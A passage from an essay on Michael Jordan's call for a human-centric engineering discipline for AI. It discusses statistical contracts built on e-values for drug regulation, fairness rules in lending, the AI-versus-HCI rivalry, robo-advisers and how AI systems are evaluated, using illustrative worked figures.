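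Jordan's remark that drivers would pay "in some currency" suggests an answer that he did not work out. If 30 of the 100 drivers can use road A each day, a month of 20 working days has 600 fast trips, or six per driver. The city could give everyone six credits that they cannot sell. Drivers would use them on the days they were most rushed, and the rich would have no advantage. The credits would still favour people whose emergencies are rare over people who are always short of time. This is a market in Jordan's sense, and he has said markets existed before capitalism and do not depend on it.

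Jordan also accepted that markets need regulation. He compared them to gravity, which sometimes brings down bridges but which civil engineers have to respect and tame. Unlike gravity, though, markets affect rich and poor differently. Regulation would matter even in the simple road example. Tolls of $4 and $14 would sort the drivers identically, but the higher toll would take an extra $300 a morning from the people in a hurry, and a private company running the road would have a strong incentive to charge it.

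### The 2025 paper

In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan turned these suggestions into a research programme that would combine three styles of thinking. Computational thinking breaks a problem into modules and makes solutions work at scale, inferential thinking draws conclusions about cases nobody has seen yet, and economic thinking deals with people who have their own interests and private knowledge. Private knowledge creates uncertainty that more data does not remove, since people who gain by hiding something will keep hiding it.

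Jordan applies the same thinking to language models. A search engine uses writers' work but sends them readers in return, whereas a language model answers readers' questions itself, so the writers lose those visitors. Partly for this reason, he thinks a market is a better metaphor for emerging AI systems than a chatbot or a personal secretary.

His most detailed example is the statistical contract, which does for a drug regulator roughly what the toll does for the app. A company may know that its drug is useless when the regulator does not. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the usual way of testing drugs does nothing to discourage such a company from running a trial. Suppose, for illustration, that a trial costs $10 million, a licence is worth $1 billion, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The company's expected profit is 5% of $1 billion minus the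 $10 million, or $40 million. If enough companies take this gamble, many useless drugs will reach the market even though every trial followed the rules.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) describe the contract in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*. The regulator announces an entry cost, C, and a menu of rewards that depend on the trial's results. The company decides whether to pay C. If it does, it picks a reward from the menu, runs the trial and collects R(X), the amount the chosen reward pays for those results. The regulator must design the menu so that the average of R(X) is no more than C whenever the drug does not work.

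Dividing the reward R(X) by C gives a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the drug is useless. Statisticians call this an e-value, and it behaves like the payout on a $1 bet, at fair or worse odds, that the drug works. A large payout is therefore evidence against the claim that the drug is useless. Jordan and three colleagues proved that a contract removes the incentive to gamble if and only if every reward on the menu is an e-value multiplied by C. Chugg and colleagues remark that this follows almost directly from the definition, so the advance was more in connecting a statistical tool to an economic problem than in the difficulty of the proof.

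In the illustration, the regulator could offer two rewards. A company that passes the usual test could earn up to $200 million, 20 times the cost of the trial. A company that passes a stricter test, which a useless drug has only a 1% chance of passing, could receive the full licence. Suppose an effective drug passes the usual test 90% of the time and the stricter one 73% of the time.

| Rule | Expected profit from a useless drug | Expected profit from a drug that works |
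|---|---|---|
| Usual test, full licence | $40 million | $890 million |
| Usual test, earnings capped at $200 million | $0 | $170 million |
| Stricter test, full licence | $0 | $720 million |

A company that knows its drug is useless can no longer expect to gain from a trial, while a company with a good drug still has a strong reason to run one. The regulator achieves this without learning what either company knows. But the stricter test also rejects more drugs that work.

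The contract does not deter a company that sincerely believes its useless drug works. It also assumes that the regulator can cap what the company earns from a licence, and that the company gains nothing outside the contract. If announcing a trial raises the company's share price, testing a useless drug may again be worthwhile.

Real trials also run for years, and a regulator may want to grant partial approval on early results. Chugg and colleagues extend the contract to this case by tracking the evidence as it accumulates from a starting level of 1. If the drug is useless, the chance that the evidence ever reaches level a is at most 1/a. If the company pays $10 million to enter, the regulator could therefore let it earn $50 million when the evidence reaches 10 and another $250 million when it reaches 50. With a useless drug, each of these amounts is worth at most $5 million on average, so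 the company can't expect to earn back more than its $10 million, even if it chooses the best moment to stop. They also cite related work on contracts that protect users of AI services from a provider that secretly switches them to a worse model.

Jordan acknowledges that little of his programme exists. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that researchers had not yet done enough of this work for him to have "tons and tons of great examples", and that his group had been studying problems of modest scale.

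## What the new field should be and whom it should serve

Market design is only one part of the discipline Jordan wanted. In his 2018 essay, he called for a "human-centric engineering discipline" that would do for large systems of data and decisions what civil engineering did for bridges. People put up buildings and bridges long before civil engineering existed, and some of these structures collapsed in ways nobody had foreseen. Jordan thought the builders of systems for medicine, transport and commerce were at the same stage.

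### Building systems that work as claimed

Jordan's other model was chemical engineering, which combined chemistry, fluid mechanics and control theory to build at large scale. The new field would similarly draw on twentieth-century ideas such as information, algorithms, uncertainty and inference. Because much of its data would come from people, it would also need the social sciences and humanities. In *5 Qs for Dr. Michael I. Jordan* (Omaar, 2020), he said the goal is often to build systems that "serve collections of people", sometimes across a whole country or the planet.

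Jordan wanted these systems to "work as claimed", so that patients and travellers would not discover errors afterwards. A structural engineer states what load a bridge can carry and checks this before traffic crosses it. The geneticist, by contrast, gave the 1 in 20 figure without stating the conditions under which it held.

A check would have taken little work. In the illustrative ultrasound figures used earlier, about 1% of all scans on the old machine show spots, compared with about 5% on the new one. Suppose a clinic adopts a rule for every new scanner: if 7 or more of the first 200 scans show spots, staff stop quoting the old risk until someone has investigated. A scanner that behaves like the old one would trigger this rule less than 1% of the time, while the new one would trigger it about 88% of the time. The clinic can apply the rule without knowing which fetuses have Down syndrome,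 but it has to make someone responsible for counting the scans that show spots.

Willett, who came to machine learning from engineering, defined engineering as integrating and adding to science and mathematics to produce "useful technology for human benefit". Her definition is more demanding than Jordan's phrase. A program that keeps people scrolling through videos until 3 a.m. may work as its makers claim, but it is hard to call that a benefit.

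### Grosz and the rivalry between two fields

Grosz agreed with Jordan that many people had failed to separate foundational understanding from engineering. She wanted both the historical lesson and the engineering dimension that she found missing from his essay to shape the new field. Jordan thought she was reviving an old quarrel, which he called the "AI-versus-HCI wars". HCI, or human-computer interaction, is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them.

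*AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009), a history by an HCI researcher who had spent years working in AI groups, describes those wars as largely about ambition and money. AI researchers wanted to build a rival to human intelligence, and governments were willing to wait for it. HCI researchers improved programs that many people were about to use. The two fields competed for funds and talent, and HCI did best when AI was out of favour.

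In 1960, after the first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed, managers at MIT's Lincoln Labs looked for new uses for two enormous computers. They gave access to a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, who built Sketchpad, the first program with a graphical user interface. Ten years later AI was back in fashion, and Marvin Minsky, one of its pioneers, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. People who believed him had little reason to work on better text editors in the meantime. When AI funding fell in the mid-1970s, influential human-computer interaction (HCI) laboratories formed at Xerox PARC, IBM and elsewhere.

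This suggests that researchers who expect machines to take over soon tend to neglect the people who have to use them in the meantime, a lesson that would fit Grosz's objection. Those people would then be the missing engineering dimension. Grudin writes that a central belief of HCI is that designers cannot get a complex interaction right by applying formal rules and have to try it out on people, "preferably early and often".

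Jordan refused both labels. He wrote that neither field had taken much interest in statistics, optimization, pattern recognition or numerical methods, the subjects he came from and that produced most of the recent progress. He cared more about connecting computers to the outside world than about using them to explore an inner world, so people could call him "HCI" if they must, in a broad sense that HCI researchers would probably reject.

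This is a fair description of his career, but it does not answer Grosz, who was asking what the new discipline should contain. Data & Society's *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (2024) cites official investigations of two crashes involving autonomous vehicles. Both vehicles had appropriate safety features, but the crashes happened because the operators rarely used them or hesitated to. Testing the features alone would not have revealed this.

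Economics, the social science that Jordan most wanted to add, does not fill the gap either. It accounts for people's preferences and private information better than for their mistakes in reading a screen. A market in which street segments bid for drivers, who respond on a screen, might be efficient in theory but dangerous to use while driving at 100 kilometres an hour.

Grosz's remedy starts with how computer scientists are taught. Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence* credits her with starting a movement at Harvard to consider ethics before anyone deploys a system. Philosophers now teach parts of many computer science courses there.

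### Lo's case for modelling human lapses

Lo also started from how people actually behave. According to the Brower Center's *Artificial Stupidity*, a summary of his lecture on financial technology, finance lacks an algorithmic understanding of human behaviour "as it is, rather than as it should be". In *Why robo-advisers need artificial stupidity*, Lo applies this to the programs that manage people's savings, arguing that smarter algorithms cannot yet stop savers from making bad decisions.

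One such decision is to sell everything in a crash. According to an MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast about Lo's work, about 4% to 5% of households sell all their shares when markets fall by more than 25%. Suppose a household has $100,000 in shares and panics once it has lost 20%. The market falls by 25%, the household sells for $75,000, and it misses the recovery. An adviser program that had predicted the panic could have put $60,000 in shares and left $40,000 in cash. The household would then have lost only 15% in the crash, leaving it with $85,000, and would have held on and got back to $100,000. The drawback is slower growth in good years. If shares rise by 10%, the household gains only 6%, ignoring interest on the cash.

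Jordan's best-known reply was that this is intelligence augmentation under another name, but he had a better one. He agreed with Lo that modern AI is "too powerful a set of tools to entrust to the likes of Homo sapiens", and that humans, who evolved in the Ice Age, are prone to see false positives and to mistake correlation for causation. But if the goal is to avoid these errors, he wrote, modelling them does not seem the best way. A program can calculate the risk of Down syndrome correctly without a model of how geneticists get it wrong.

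That works when the computer can take over the faulty step. But the household can always log in and sell, so a program that ignores the household's fear will give advice the household doesn't follow. Lo's proposal is strongest when people keep the final decision, as they presumably often will in human-centric systems.

Lo described a unified field that had splintered. Jordan instead described classical AI researchers who had done little machine learning and suddenly found their discipline back in the news, which delighted some and made others uncomfortable. Grudin's account partly supports both men. In the AI boom of the 1980s, researchers used the term "AI" sparingly and preferred names such as "expert systems" and "machine learning". One field already had several names, as Lo would expect, and the choice of name was partly about selling the work, as Jordan suspected.

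Lo also called data science "a very worthy competitor" to statistics. Jordan said he knew no data scientist who saw it that way, and described data science as including both statisticians and the researchers who build databases and distributed systems. That is why Candès, Duchi and Sabatti, all statisticians, could use the name without feeling that they had joined a rival field. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists 16 discussions of a later article by Donoho on data science. The contributors include the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Peter Rousseeuw and the database researcher Juliana Freire, a mixture that fits Jordan's description better than Lo's.

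### Crane and Matarić on the purpose of the systems

Crane wrote that for the humanist, intelligence augmentation "must now and forever be our goal", and that machine learning matters only if it makes people more intelligent and deepens their understanding. Jordan enjoyed the comment, but Crane's standard is stricter than his own. Under Jordan's definition, a program that translates Homer augments anyone who cannot read Greek, whereas under Crane's that depends on how the reader uses the translation. A student learns almost nothing by pasting it into an essay but may learn a great deal by using it to work through the Greek line by line.

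Matarić made a similar point about health. She builds socially assistive robots, which give social rather than physical support in rehabilitation, education and therapy, as *Personalizing Interactions* in Communications of the ACM explains. She argued in her commentary that health and long life depend on "physical activity, social connectedness, and a sense of purpose", and Jordan took this as a reminder to choose a system's overall goal with care. Engineers could score a robot for a stroke patient by how quickly she gets a cup of tea, but then the best robot would fetch the cup for her. If they scored it by how well she can use her arm in six months, the best robot would encourage her to fetch it herself.

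### Fairness and a lending example

Candès, Duchi and Sabatti warned about the limits that machines inherit from people. Jordan responded with the example of eyesight, where instruments that detect more than visible light have been useful. In lending, these limits can include prejudice. A program trained on loan officers' past decisions will learn to turn down the people they turned down, whether or not those people would have repaid.

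The three statisticians discussed fairness in terms of equality of opportunity, which Jordan contrasted with naive attempts at equality of outcome. In lending, the usual formal definition of equality of opportunity is that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Equality of outcome means the lender approves the same share of each group.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. The lender approves 76 people from group A, including 72 (90%) of the 80 who would repay. The table shows what happens to group B under three rules (all figures are illustrative).

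| Rule for group B | Approved | Approved among the 50 who would repay | Approved borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's existing rule | 35 | 30 (60%) | 5 |
| Equality of opportunity | 57 | 45 (90%) | 12 |
| Equality of outcome | 76 | 49 (98%) | 27 |

The existing rule is unfair to reliable borrowers in group B, who are much less likely to get a loan than reliable borrowers in group A. Equality of opportunity removes that gap. Equality of outcome goes further, but most of the extra loans go to people who cannot repay them and may end up with debts and a ruined credit record.

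Jordan described equality of outcome as "treating everyone the same", which is misleading. A lender that applies one cut-off score to all applicants treats them the same in an obvious sense, but could still produce the first row of the table.

Equality of opportunity has weaknesses too. It takes the difference between 80 and 50 as given, even if group B repays less often because employers have underpaid its members for decades. It is also hard to verify, because a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. To fill in the middle column, the lender would have to approve some applicants it expects to default, or use evidence from another lender, which raises the provenance problem of whether that evidence applies to its own applicants.

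Jordan suggested going further and asking whether a system respects everyone's "utilities", meaning how much each result is worth to each person. A loan to repair the van someone needs for work may be worth far more than a loan of the same size for a holiday. None of the three rules in the table accounts for this difference.

### Welling and the role of industry

Jordan declined to name the new discipline. Welling (2019) suggested "intelligence engineering" in the title of *Artificial Intelligence versus Intelligence Engineering*. He also stressed industry's role, and he has proved right about its importance. Companies built AlphaGo, Waymo's taxis and Claude, and few universities could pay for the computing such systems need.

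Jordan objected to the repeated claim by some of these companies that "AI will solve the problem." He called it a feint that lets a company avoid rethinking a business model based on an easy but unhealthy use of the internet. He said he had a particular company in mind but did not name it. Many readers in 2019 would have thought of Facebook, which made its money from advertising and whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told the US Senate the year before that he was counting on future AI tools to deal with hate speech.

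Private firms also build bridges, but they do not decide alone whether a bridge is safe. Siddarth, Jordan and their colleagues warned that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power and decision-making "in an engineering elite". A new engineering discipline could make this worse if its members also decided what counts as a human benefit. Jordan's answer was to bring in other fields, and some of their members are interested. In *Field Theory*, Nelson (2026) argues that AI requires social scientists to revisit their theories of technology and society, study AI systems in their own right, and reckon with AI as a research tool. Jordan would want them involved earlier, while engineers are still designing the system.

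### Engineering principles in 2026

In 2025 Jordan still wrote of the "aspiration that a new human-centric engineering field will emerge". His caution looks justified for the most capable systems. As in his ultrasound example, results from one setting may not hold in another. The companies that build language models can report how a model did on a set of tests, but they have no accepted way to calculate how it will behave in situations the tests left out. A civil engineer in this position would know that a beam had held in the laboratory but not whether it would hold in the bridge.

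Easier replication will not solve this problem. In a later article, Donoho credits shared data, shared code and open competitions with making computational research quick to reproduce. But rerunning the British ultrasound study on its original data would have given the same answer, which would still have been wrong for the new scanner.

Weather forecasting shows what dependable practice with AI can look like. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters would assess the company's experimental AI predictions of tropical storms. The center compares its own forecasts with what each storm did and publishes the errors every year, so it already had an established way to judge a new model. Forecasters know how far off a prediction was within a week or so.

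Developers often can't judge a language model's work by checking it against a later event, as they can with the hurricane model's forecasts. A language model also has a much broader job, which may include both writing software and discussing a bereavement. The hurricane model only predicts where a storm will go, and forecasters and local officials have to persuade people to evacuate.
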